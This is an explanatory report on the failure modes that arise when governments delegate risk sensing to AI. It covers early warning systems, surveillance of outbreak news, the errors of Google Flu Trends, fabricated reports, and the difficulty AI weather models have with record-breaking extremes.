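# Failure modes when societies delegate global risk sensing to AI systems

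## How societies watch for large risks, and what AI now does in that work

Risk sensing means collecting and interpreting signs that a large-scale harm, such as an epidemic, cyclone, famine, war or banking crisis, may be coming. States have long done this with weather stations, disease registers, diplomats and bank inspectors. Governments and international bodies now hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

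In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Seismometers around the Pacific recorded the shaking (the *source* of the signal), and software picked it out of the background noise and estimated its location and size (*detection*). The estimate was far above the magnitude at which the US-run Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii treats an undersea earthquake as a possible tsunami (the *alarm threshold*). Duty scientists there work out which coasts the waves could reach and when (*interpretation*). *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (Global Issues, 2026, with text from UN News) reports that the centre sent its first threat messages within ten minutes. These messages are advice, and each country's authorities choose what to tell their public (*decision*). Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out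 of high-risk parts of the Galápagos hours before waves of about 1.3 metres came ashore (*public action*). In the last step, agencies compare their forecasts with what happened and ask whether to change the threshold (*review*).

The Pacific system is conventional, and none of those steps requires AI. A learned model could take over several of them, though, and the mistakes it can make depend on the step. A model used for detection can miss the earthquake, while one used for interpretation can misidentify the coast at risk even after the earthquake has been detected.

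Evidence of a danger often reaches decision-makers through more than one *channel*, a route with its own data, method and staff. When a glacier collapsed in Nepal in August 2026, monsoon flood warning systems were in place, but the torrent swept many people away before they could send the data that would have set off the warnings. *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) reports that phone calls from people further up the valley still saved some lives. One headmaster evacuated 900 pupils without an official alert.

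### What an early warning system includes

The United Nations defines an early warning system as "an integrated system of hazard monitoring, forecasting and prediction" combined with risk assessment, communication and preparedness. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, by Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, quotes the definition in full. Such a system is meant to let people, firms and governments act before a hazard arrives. A satellite, a forecasting model or a siren is therefore only one part of it.

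The UN's Early Warnings for All initiative, which began in 2022 and aims to cover everyone on Earth by the end of 2027, divides early warning into four parts. Risk knowledge means knowing who and what could be harmed. Monitoring and forecasting covers the source, the detection and the threshold. Communication means getting the warning to the people who need it, and preparedness means that they have somewhere to go and a way to get there.

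Interpretation draws on both of the first two parts, because the same hazard can do very different amounts of harm. A few weeks before the floods that devastated western Germany in July 2021, similar weather hit the north-east of the country with almost no impact. Reichstein and colleagues explain that the land there is less hilly and the soil sandier, so the rain soaked in. A perfect rainfall forecast would not have been enough to distinguish the two cases.

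Researchers describe a weather warning as a chain of six stages: observation, weather forecast, hazard forecast, impact forecast, warning and decision. They call the gaps between the stages the "five bridges of death" because a warning has to cross all of them. If each crossing succeeds nine times in ten, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent. Improving the forecast alone would raise that to at most 66 per cent if it repaired only one crossing.

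Each year the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) count the countries that report having an early warning system for more than one kind of hazard. The 2026 edition of WMO's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, published on 11 November, gives the latest count as 136 countries, 70 per cent of the total, according to the UN News text in Global Issues. The previous count, in WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025), was 119.

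A country can report a system that is far from complete. Jessop and colleagues, who saw a draft of the 2026 edition, write that only 64 of the 136, or about a third of the world's countries, had capability in all four parts. Warnings also reach people unevenly. In a 2025 survey cited in the draft, 80 per cent of people who had lived through a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning, but the share was 95 per cent in East Asia and 47 per cent in Central and Western Africa.

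The UN bodies also found that disaster mortality is 6.1 times higher in countries with limited to moderate warning systems than in countries with substantial to comprehensive ones. Warnings surely account for some of that gap. But countries that can afford a comprehensive system can usually also afford sturdier houses and better hospitals, so the ratio overstates how much a warning system alone would reduce deaths in a poor country.

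### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Arguments about warning systems often go wrong because people use the same word, usually "accuracy", for different quantities. To distinguish them, suppose a health ministry watches 20 districts for 50 weeks, or 1,000 district-weeks. An outbreak begins in 100 of those district-weeks, and the ministry's system raises an alarm in 170.

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
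| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is how often the event happens, whether or not there is a signal, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real events that the system detects, here 80 of 100. The other 20 are *misses*, real events for which nobody received a timely warning. An alarm that sounds after the hospitals have filled therefore counts as a miss.

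The *false-positive rate* is the share of uneventful cases in which the system raises an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10 per cent. *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of alarms that are real, here 80 of 170, or 47 per cent. These are the two measures people most often confuse. A minister who hears that the false-positive rate is 10 per cent may well expect nine alarms in ten to be genuine, but here fewer than half are.

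The number of misses is the hardest cell of the table to fill in. The ministry can check each of its 170 alarms, but it learns of the 20 missed outbreaks only if somebody finds them through another channel.

### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system filter, interpret or decide what people would otherwise have judged themselves. How much judgment an institution gives up depends on which of these three tasks it delegates.

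At the lowest degree of delegation, AI sorts material for people to read. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a platform called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which gathers news articles and other public reports and sorts them by category for analysts, who flag the ones worth pursuing. This method, called event-based surveillance, involves searching news, reports and rumours for signs of outbreaks instead of counting reported cases. In Ghana, more than 50 people from the health, veterinary, environmental, food and drug, and disaster agencies use the platform to monitor and verify signals and share them with each other, according to its newsletter (EIOS, 2025). Sorting is mostly harmless for articles that reach an analyst's screen, because a person then reads them. But if the software ranks an article too low for anyone to open, no analyst can overrule it.

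At the next level of delegation, AI interprets the material. The World Bank's ZeroHungerAI uses large language models, text-trained AI systems that can read, summarise and answer questions, to turn local news into frequent numerical indicators of food insecurity. Dodd and Alterman, in *AI and Global Food Security*, present it as a way to strengthen existing warning systems with signals they would otherwise lack. Users of such an indicator receive a number instead of reading the articles. If they doubt the number, they have to go back to the articles to check it, which is the work the tool is meant to save them.

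At the highest degree, AI triggers the warning itself. When its output crosses a threshold, the alert goes out without human review. Since 2007, Japan's computers have automatically sent the public earthquake warnings within seconds of the first tremor, but they follow rules that seismologists wrote. Google's river-flood service is a closer example because it forecasts river flow with a neural network, a kind of model that learns from examples. Google shows the public a flood alert when the forecast passes a danger level. This is still only a partial example, because people set that level in advance and governments order the evacuations. A full example would be a state that let a learned model issue its official evacuation order with no official involved.

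Institutions can drift towards the third degree without choosing it. In anticipatory action, aid agencies agree in advance to send money or staff once a forecast passes a set value. The Malagasy Red Cross activated part of such a plan before Tropical Cyclone Gezani reached Madagascar in February 2026. According to Global Issues, agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025 and reached 9.6 million people. The rule stays the same whichever model supplies the forecast. If a weather service replaces a physics-based model, which solves equations for the atmosphere, with an AI model trained on past weather, AI output will trigger the release of money even though nobody at the aid agency decided to use AI.

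### What AI does in five fields

EIOS is the main international example in epidemics, and more than 110 states use it. WHO launched version 2.0 in Berlin on 13 October 2025 with the European Commission and the German health ministry (WHO, 2025). According to EIOS, the new version adds AI, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and a contractor, Adappt.ai, helped to build it. WHO planned to retire the old version by the end of 2025, which would put all national users on the same platform. People still do most of the work after detection. They establish whether a rumour is true, judge how far the disease might spread, and decide on a response.

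Research on epidemic warning is well ahead of that. Villanueva-Miranda, Xiao and Xie (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, reviewed 67 studies, including one that predicts dengue in the Indonesian city of Semarang from weather and case records and another that uses Italian food-safety audits to predict *Salmonella* outbreaks. They list earlier detection and better predictions among the main benefits, and poor data and opaque models among the main problems. The 67 include an editorial, which the review's own rules exclude, and a study of heart disease and stroke, and many of the others are themselves reviews. The review is a fair guide to what researchers are trying, but a weak guide to the systems health ministries run every day.

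AI has gone furthest in weather forecasting. The new models are trained on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather with the modelling errors corrected, and learn how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Reichstein and colleagues report that these models outperform conventional ones on global forecasts several days ahead. They do better because conventional models divide the atmosphere into boxes and must approximate anything smaller than a box, for which no perfect theory exists. Learning from corrected records reduces this problem. AI has another advantage in forecasting rain over the next few hours because it can use radar observations directly.

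Weather agencies now use AI models in operational forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on which many national services rely, has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Forecasters in the national services still compare the models, work out what the weather will mean locally, and issue warnings.

Food crises develop over months, and the systems that monitor them combine data on rainfall, prices, harvests and fighting. The UN World Food Programme's HungerMap LIVE platform has piloted a model in four countries that predicts food consumption in each region over the following 60 days. In Kenya, the University of California, Berkeley, worked with the National Drought Management Authority on a tool that forecasts acute malnutrition and shows the results on an internal government dashboard. The team designed the model with the officials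 who would use it, and added rainfall and vegetation data to what the authority already collected. Dodd and Alterman want local experts to validate the inputs to such models and interpret the outputs, because informal markets and local politics affect hunger but may not appear in the data.

Conflict forecasts inform briefings and budgets but do not trigger public alarms. VIEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly machine-learning forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, for countries and for smaller areas, up to three years ahead. Researchers use news and other reports to compile the record of past violence on which the models are trained, and diplomats and aid planners decide how much weight to give a forecast.

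In financial supervision, AI is mostly used to process documents. The European Central Bank gives its bank supervisors a tool called Athena, which searches and classifies very large collections of supervisory documents. Supervisors still judge whether a bank is in danger and what to demand of it. Here, too, the process usually stops short of a public warning, in this case because a regulator who announced that a bank might fail could start the run on deposits that it feared. Unlike storms, depositors react to forecasts, and to some extent so do armies and grain traders.

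### Why institutions delegate

The UN encourages the use of AI in early warning. In *Deliver early warnings for all*, Guterres (2026) called for greater investment in AI-powered warning systems. UNDRR's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems* cites speed, scale and analytical capacity as reasons to use AI, but asks for human oversight wherever lives are at stake.

The most obvious reason to use AI is the volume of data. Flood and storm systems do not use all the available local radar, gauge and satellite data, and food-security systems leave much of the data from social media and markets unused, according to Reichstein and colleagues. A ministry with a handful of analysts also cannot read everything that one region's press prints in a day. Without a machine to sort it, the analysts would rely on the sources they already know, which would also filter the news they see.

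The first sign of an outbreak may be a few lines in a provincial newspaper, in a language that nobody on the monitoring team reads. Machine translation lets one team monitor sources that would otherwise require readers of dozens of languages, most of whom would find nothing on most days.

Speed matters most for hazards that leave the least time to respond. A glacier researcher told Jessop and colleagues that once a debris flow begins below one of Peru's glacial lakes, the authorities have 15 to 20 minutes to evacuate people. Typhoon Rai strengthened so quickly in the hours before it struck the Philippines in 2021 that people had little time to prepare. Physics-based models that represent individual storm clouds are slow to run. A machine-learning model takes a lot of computing to train but can then produce a forecast in minutes, so forecasters can run it more often and for more places.

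Software that reads, sorts and forecasts can also save much of the time people spend watching for risks, but it cannot replace the instruments that collect the data. In eastern Lima, more than 60 volunteers measure rainfall, one of them from her roof with a homemade gauge, and send the readings to the authorities over WhatsApp. Some give up because they have to earn a living. The African Development Bank's head of climate policy estimates that Africa needs an extra $5 billion to $10 billion of investment in warning systems, part of it for infrastructure. AI makes interpreting data much cheaper, but collecting it costs about as much as before, so a country with few instruments gains less from AI than a country with many.

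Better average accuracy is another reason to use AI. It is the strongest reason in weather forecasting and a less certain one elsewhere. A weather service that kept a less accurate model out of caution would give the public worse forecasts on most days of the year, but societies keep warning systems for the rare days when there is serious danger.

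## Gaps and distortions in the data the systems read

A warning model can run exactly as its designers intended and still give the wrong answer if its data are incomplete or distorted. Some places produce very little data. Authorities sometimes report late or hide what they know. People can change their behaviour, so that a signal that used to rise and fall with a danger no longer does. Someone can also plant false data.

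### Where weather observations are sparse

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) builds its analysis by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own previous short-range forecast, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. The readings correct the old forecast, so where they are few, the analysis consists mostly of that forecast, including its errors. AI models generally start from the same kind of analysis, so they start with the same errors.

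Sparse observations also affect AI models during training. Most of these models learned from a reanalysis called ERA5, which has known biases in African rainfall because too few instruments there supplied data. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of forecasts over Africa, cites growing evidence that AI models lose skill at least as steeply as physics-based ones when observations become scarcer.

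Many weather stations are missing. WMO sets its 193 members a minimum standard for measuring the weather, the Global Basic Observing Network. NewsNext's *Data gaps hinder AI's disaster forecasting potential* (2026), which covered a briefing for the COP31 climate conference, reports that by the third quarter of 2026, 65 members met the standard for surface measurements, but only about 32 met it for the upper air, and that number had stopped rising. Stations also cost money to run after they are built. The New Statesman's *Ghana must improve meteorological infrastructure to utilize AI* (2026) reports that Ghana's weather agency had revenue of 77.42 million cedis but a negative operating cash flow of 3.87 million because of its high recurrent costs.

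People in poorer countries already get much worse forecasts. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites Linsenmeier and Shrader's finding that a temperature forecast for seven days ahead in a rich country is more accurate than one for the next day in a poor country. AI may widen the gap. When researchers compared the European centre's AI model with its physics-based one, the AI model was better overall, but it improved forecasts most in wealthy and densely populated regions. Besides missing instruments, the coarse resolution of AI models is probably another reason. Much of Africa's rain falls from storms too small for the current global models, which divide the world into squares about 25 kilometres wide.

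*Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) argues for using AI anyway, because many African states can't afford radars and dense station networks, while a trained model is cheap to run. It cites GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that beat the European centre's main physics-based forecast on 99.7 per cent of the measures tested in the lower atmosphere. This is a good reason to use the models, since a weather service that could never afford a supercomputer can now run a global forecast. It is a weaker reason to put off buying instruments, because scores like GraphCast's depend on what the testers compare the forecast with. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, compared forecasts with ground stations as well as with ERA5, and found the largest errors against the ground stations, especially for wind. A test against ERA5 shows how well a model reproduces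 the kind of data it learned from, and a country with few stations has little else to test it against.

The European centre is testing an AI system that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis in between. That could remove errors that the analysis introduces, but the system still needs observations. The centre also estimates how much new observations would improve its forecasts (Snell, 2026, *Building tomorrow’s weather and climate observing systems*). These estimates could help donors decide where to pay for the next station.

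### Outbreak news in 24 countries

Event-based surveillance depends on news coverage, which is at least as uneven as the network of weather stations. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) measured how this unevenness affects two systems: HealthMap, which collects online news, expert mailing lists and official alerts, and EIOS, which takes in reports from HealthMap and other services. The study covered 24 countries from 15 of the zones that epidemiologists use to track the spread of influenza, and tested the systems on seasonal flu because it recurs often enough to count. It used 22,722 HealthMap reports from January 2013 to July 2019, and EIOS reports from the system's launch in November 2017 to the end of 2019.

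The researchers used FluNet, in which WHO publishes weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed flu cases, as their gold standard. FluNet does not mark the week in which an epidemic begins, so they found it with a statistical method that splits a series of weekly numbers into blocks with different averages and calculates, for each week, the probability that a new block starts there. They took the first such change on a rising curve as the onset. They then applied the same method to the weekly number of news reports and compared the two dates. They counted a detection as timely if it came within two weeks before or after the onset. Official flu figures usually arrive more than two weeks late, so a news alarm inside that window could still have given officials new information.

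The two data sets together contained 238 outbreaks. The systems detected 175 of them (73.5 per cent) at some point, but only 22 (9.2 per cent) within the two-week window.

| | HealthMap | EIOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Countries with no timely detection | 12 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Countries where it detected every outbreak eventually | 6 | 9 |
| Best timely result in any country | 2 of 7 outbreaks | 1 of 2 outbreaks |
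| Positive predictive value, lowest to highest country | 9% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The figure of 73.5 per cent overstates the systems' performance because a flu epidemic lasts for months, and an alarm in any of those weeks counts as a success. If an epidemic lasts 12 weeks, a machine that sounds alarms at random, with a one-in-ten chance each week, will sound at least one during 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent, of epidemics. Timing matters more to a health ministry. In 15 of the 24 countries, more than half of the outbreak was already over, on average, when EIOS detected it, and doctors would have noticed it by then.

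The two-week window can also be too strict. HealthMap detected every outbreak in the United States, with an average of 94 per cent of the outbreak still to come, but only two of its seven detections counted as timely. Some of the other five probably came more than two weeks before the onset, and the researchers excluded alarms that early because they could not tell them from false ones. In India, which has no clear flu season, HealthMap detected 55 per cent of outbreaks, with half of the outbreak still to come.

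HealthMap did better in countries with more news reports and higher human development, and EIOS did better further from the equator. These and the other factors the researchers tested explained only 14 to 59 per cent of the variation, depending on the measure. HealthMap collected few reports in 12 countries whose official language it did not search, but language made no clear difference to performance after the researchers controlled for the other factors. The study covered 24 countries, too few to separate all of these influences.

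The study is a harsh test for two reasons. Flu is so ordinary that newspapers may ignore it until the hospitals are busy, and Ganser and colleagues expect such systems to do better with something like Ebola. The test also only counted reports, whereas EIOS analysts read them. A language model could in principle recognise the importance of a single early article, which would barely change a count. So AI might well beat 22 out of 238, but it would still be limited by the lack of articles to read, since in many of these countries they came late or hardly at all.

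### Late and suppressed reports

The people who know about an outbreak often have reasons to keep quiet. A country that reports bird flu may lose poultry exports and have to cull its flocks. In April 2003 China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing over their handling of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. Even the best model would have shown a small outbreak if it had relied on the previous day's official figures.

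News monitoring is supposed to get round this problem. *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza* (Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues, 2023) tested how well it does so. National authorities notified the World Organisation for Animal Health of 351 bird flu outbreaks between July 2018 and June 2019. In English-language news, the French tool PADI-web found 199 of them and HealthMap found 60. PADI-web found 47 of the 351 outbreaks (13 per cent) before the official notification, and HealthMap found 26 (7 per cent).

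The researchers then traced each story to whoever first released the information. The early stories came mainly from national and local veterinary authorities, which had told the public at home before notifying the international body. The tools were therefore good at avoiding delays caused by slow paperwork. If a government had told nobody, the tools would have lost this source too, although a farmer or a local reporter might still have talked.

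In the 24-country study, Ganser and colleagues found that both systems tended to perform slightly better at detection where the press was less free, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no relationship. Censorship should make detection worse, but seasonal flu is a poor test of this because few governments would bother to hide it.

In the data, a district with no disease looks the same as a district with no laboratory or one where officials have told doctors not to report cases. If developers enter all three as zero, the model will learn to treat a lack of reports as a sign of safety. Ganser and colleagues suggest warning users whenever a system's output rests on very few reports. This would at least show users which outputs are guesses.

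### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches between 2008 and 2015, had plenty of data, but the relationship between searches and flu changed. It was a simple statistical model, unlike today's AI, but it too learned a pattern from past data and relied on that pattern continuing.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out to estimate the same number with a delay of about a day. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately, to see how closely its share of all searches had followed the CDC's figure in nine regions. They ranked the queries and kept the top 45,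 the number that gave the best results on data held back from the fitting. Then they added up the shares of those 45 queries and fitted one equation:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 queries, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). The constants β₀ and β₁ come from the fitting, and ε is the error. For 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would be perfect. The team warned that a drug recall, or panic among healthy people, could still cause a false alert.

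Google Flu Trends had earlier failed by underestimating flu. Swine flu reached the United States in spring 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) reported in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the correlation between the model's estimates and CDC data fell to 0.29 during that first wave. Nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than they had in ordinary winters with the same amount of illness. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the model showed 3 per cent of the rise above normal seasonal levels that the CDC recorded in that wave.

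In September 2009 Google switched to a new model with about 160 queries, trained on data that included the first wave. Nationally, it accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the CDC's figures in the period it was fitted to, but only 73 per cent in live use. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the worst week, in January 2013, it put flu-like illness at 10.56 per cent of doctor visits, when the CDC's figure was 4.52 per cent.

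Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues argued in *Google Disease Trends* that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season had distorted the system's data by leading worried people to search for flu. The system had a filter for sudden spikes, but the engineers had designed it for bursts of news attention, which usually last three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season.

Lazer and colleagues doubted Google's explanation because the estimate was already about 65 per cent too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed. They also doubted that the coverage was any heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic. They attributed at least part of the error to changes in Google's search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches in 2011 and to list possible diagnoses for symptoms in early 2012, and either change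 could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu.

A third explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data along with the real pattern. The designers chose from 50 million queries using only 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to match by chance or because they were popular in winter. Queries about high school basketball made the top 100, though not the final 45. A model that partly detects winter would also be likely to fail when flu arrives in spring.

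Changed search behaviour is well established for 2009, because Cook and colleagues could see the individual queries. The cause is less certain for 2011 to 2013, because outsiders never got the list of queries. When the engineers retrained the existing model on data up to 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56 to 8.21 per cent. A different fitting method brought it down to 5.82 per cent. They chose these remedies after the fact, but much of the error seems to have come from how they had built the model and how long they had gone without updating it, not from news coverage alone.

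Google adopted the new fitting method in 2013 and added a correction for media coverage. The next season's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30 per cent above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were not significantly better than a projection from two-week-old CDC figures. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) announced that Google had built a model for 2014–15 that took in CDC data as the season went on. In August 2015 Google stopped running its own site and passed the search data to the CDC and university groups (*The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, Google, 2015). The company told MobiHealthNews that this did not reflect any loss of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

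The searches did contain useful information. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) describes later models that estimate flu accurately by combining searches with past flu records. But these models need official figures to correct their estimates. Stefansen had hoped that Flu Trends would be especially helpful in countries with no official flu tracking, where nobody could have noticed that it was wrong by a factor of two.

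### Planted and machine-written reports

The Flu Trends engineers also worried about tampering. When the service launched in 2008, the New York Times printed one of the queries in the model, and searches for it rose immediately. Copeland and colleagues expected that publishing the whole list would skew the estimates until they were useless, so Google kept it secret. This made the system harder to manipulate, but it also stopped Lazer and colleagues from reproducing the results and finding out what had gone wrong.

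That episode was an accident, but deliberate deception has also moved financial markets. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1 per cent within minutes, and many observers suspected that trading programs that scan headlines had caused the drop. Prices recovered almost as fast, because reporters at the White House could see that nothing had happened. By contrast, a rumour of haemorrhagic fever in a remote district could take days to check.

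People fear that a campaign could trick a health agency into a false alarm or into overlooking a real outbreak, but this has not yet been clearly demonstrated. Ganser and colleagues mention misinformation as a risk of adding social media to these systems, but they did not measure it. The fear is still reasonable given how the systems work. When the researchers prepared the HealthMap data, they removed 9,012 duplicates from 31,796 reports by matching identification numbers. A language model can rewrite one false story as hundreds of different articles, in several languages and under the names of invented local newspapers. Each article would presumably get its own number, so matching numbers would not remove them, and a system that watches for a rise in reports would flag an outbreak. Somebody might do this to damage a rival's tourism or meat exports, or to flood analysts with false reports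 so that they do not get to the true one.

The same distortion could arise with no intent to deceive. If websites use AI to rewrite one news agency story to earn advertising revenue, the number of reports rises even though there is still only one source.

An agency could stop most fabrications by ignoring every report that official records do not confirm, but it would also throw away the early reports that it monitors the news to find. Of the 230 bird flu events that PADI-web found, 31 matched no official notification, and Valentin and colleagues could not say which of these were false and which were real outbreaks that nobody had officially reported. A well-made fake would look just like these unconfirmed events. To tell whether an outbreak is real, the agency has to send someone to the district, or at least telephone a person there who would know.

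## Events more extreme than anything in the training data

Even a complete and accurate record of the past leaves out disasters that have not happened yet. Most AI weather models learned from about four decades of ERA5 data, starting in 1979. A heatwave hotter than any in those decades is an *out-of-distribution event*, one unlike anything in the model's training data. People have built their houses, drains and hospitals for the weather they remember, so events beyond that range tend to do the most harm. Such events are also becoming more common. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

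### Average error and rare events

Developers usually train a weather model to minimise the average squared difference between its forecasts and the recorded weather. Rare events hardly affect that average, so a model could get every tropical cyclone badly wrong and still have an excellent score. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026).

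Training on squared error also favors cautious forecasts. Suppose that weather like today's leads to a temperature of 35°C nine times in ten and 45°C the tenth time. A model that always forecasts 36°C has an average squared error of 9. Forecasting 35°C gives 10, and forecasting 45°C gives 90. In general, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, written E[Y | X], where X is the weather now and Y is the weather to come. So the model learns to forecast 36°C, a temperature that never occurs, and on the dangerous day it is nine degrees too low. More data would not change this, because 36°C minimizes the error the developers chose to train on.

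This problem affects deterministic models, which give one forecast. Probabilistic models produce a set of different forecasts, called an ensemble, and about a tenth of those forecasts should show 45°C.

Extrapolation is a separate difficulty, because a neural network fits a pattern to its examples, and beyond them the data no longer determine what it will do. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment with the Lorenz equations, a simple system that mathematicians use to study chaos. A network trained on the system's whole range of behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers left part of that range out of the training data, the network did very poorly on the missing part.

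A physics-based model uses the same equations at 50°C as at 40°C, regardless of the previous record. It still makes errors, but there is no particular reason for them to grow once a temperature passes the old maximum. Researchers have tested this theoretical argument by deleting extreme events from an AI model's training data and by waiting for the weather to break records.

### Training a model without strong cyclones

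In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that needed little enough computing power to be retrained many times. The pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so the researchers deleted every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the training data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three steps of the hurricane scale.

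To test whether having less data could by itself make a model do worse, the team trained a control version on a set of the same size, deleting moments at random but keeping every strong storm. Another version lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and another only in the North Atlantic. Including a version trained on all the data, there were five versions, and the team trained each one five times from different random starting values.

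The team tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within 24 hours in 2023. The team made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version. In almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions, the pressure dropped below 970 hPa, the threshold for a Category 5 storm in ERA5, but about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The pattern was the same for the other storms. Even when the team started this version from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

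An emergency manager using that version would have expected a Category 3 hurricane, with no hint that the forecast was unreliable. Yet that version predicted ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well as the full version did. A good record on these is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast the strength of an unprecedented storm.

The versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better. The one without strong Western Pacific storms forecast three of the 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the full version, apparently because it had learned from hurricanes in other oceans. Large winter storms outside the tropics did not help, although they remained in all the training sets and had equally low pressures. They get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones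 get it from condensing moisture, so their wind and pressure are related differently. The model needed examples of storms with the same mechanism, but these could come from another part of the world.

Within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre, the forecasts also violated a basic physical law, the balance of forces between pressure and wind. The same was true of the full version, which still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the missing examples are a better explanation for the failure than this violation.

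Learning from other regions probably also explains the best-known success of AI models on an unprecedented event. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. This was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and the European centre's AI model nevertheless forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, Messori and colleagues report. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this "translocation", because the models could draw on similar storms elsewhere in their training data. The cyclone experiment suggests that a storm with no equivalent anywhere would have been much harder to forecast, and a duty forecaster cannot easily tell in advance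 whether a storm has one.

### Hot, cold and windy records

Local records are a looser test than deleted storms, since some have equivalents elsewhere, but there are far more of them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record, so record warmth in January counted as well as record heat in August. The year 2020 alone produced 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells, so these records are not separate events.

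The study, published in April, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. GraphCast and FuXi, but not Pangu-Weather, also had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in the first few days, when people are most likely to act on a forecast.

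The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. The errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling. The three models also tended to miss the same records, so consulting all three would have helped less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and that weather services should keep running physics-based models alongside them.

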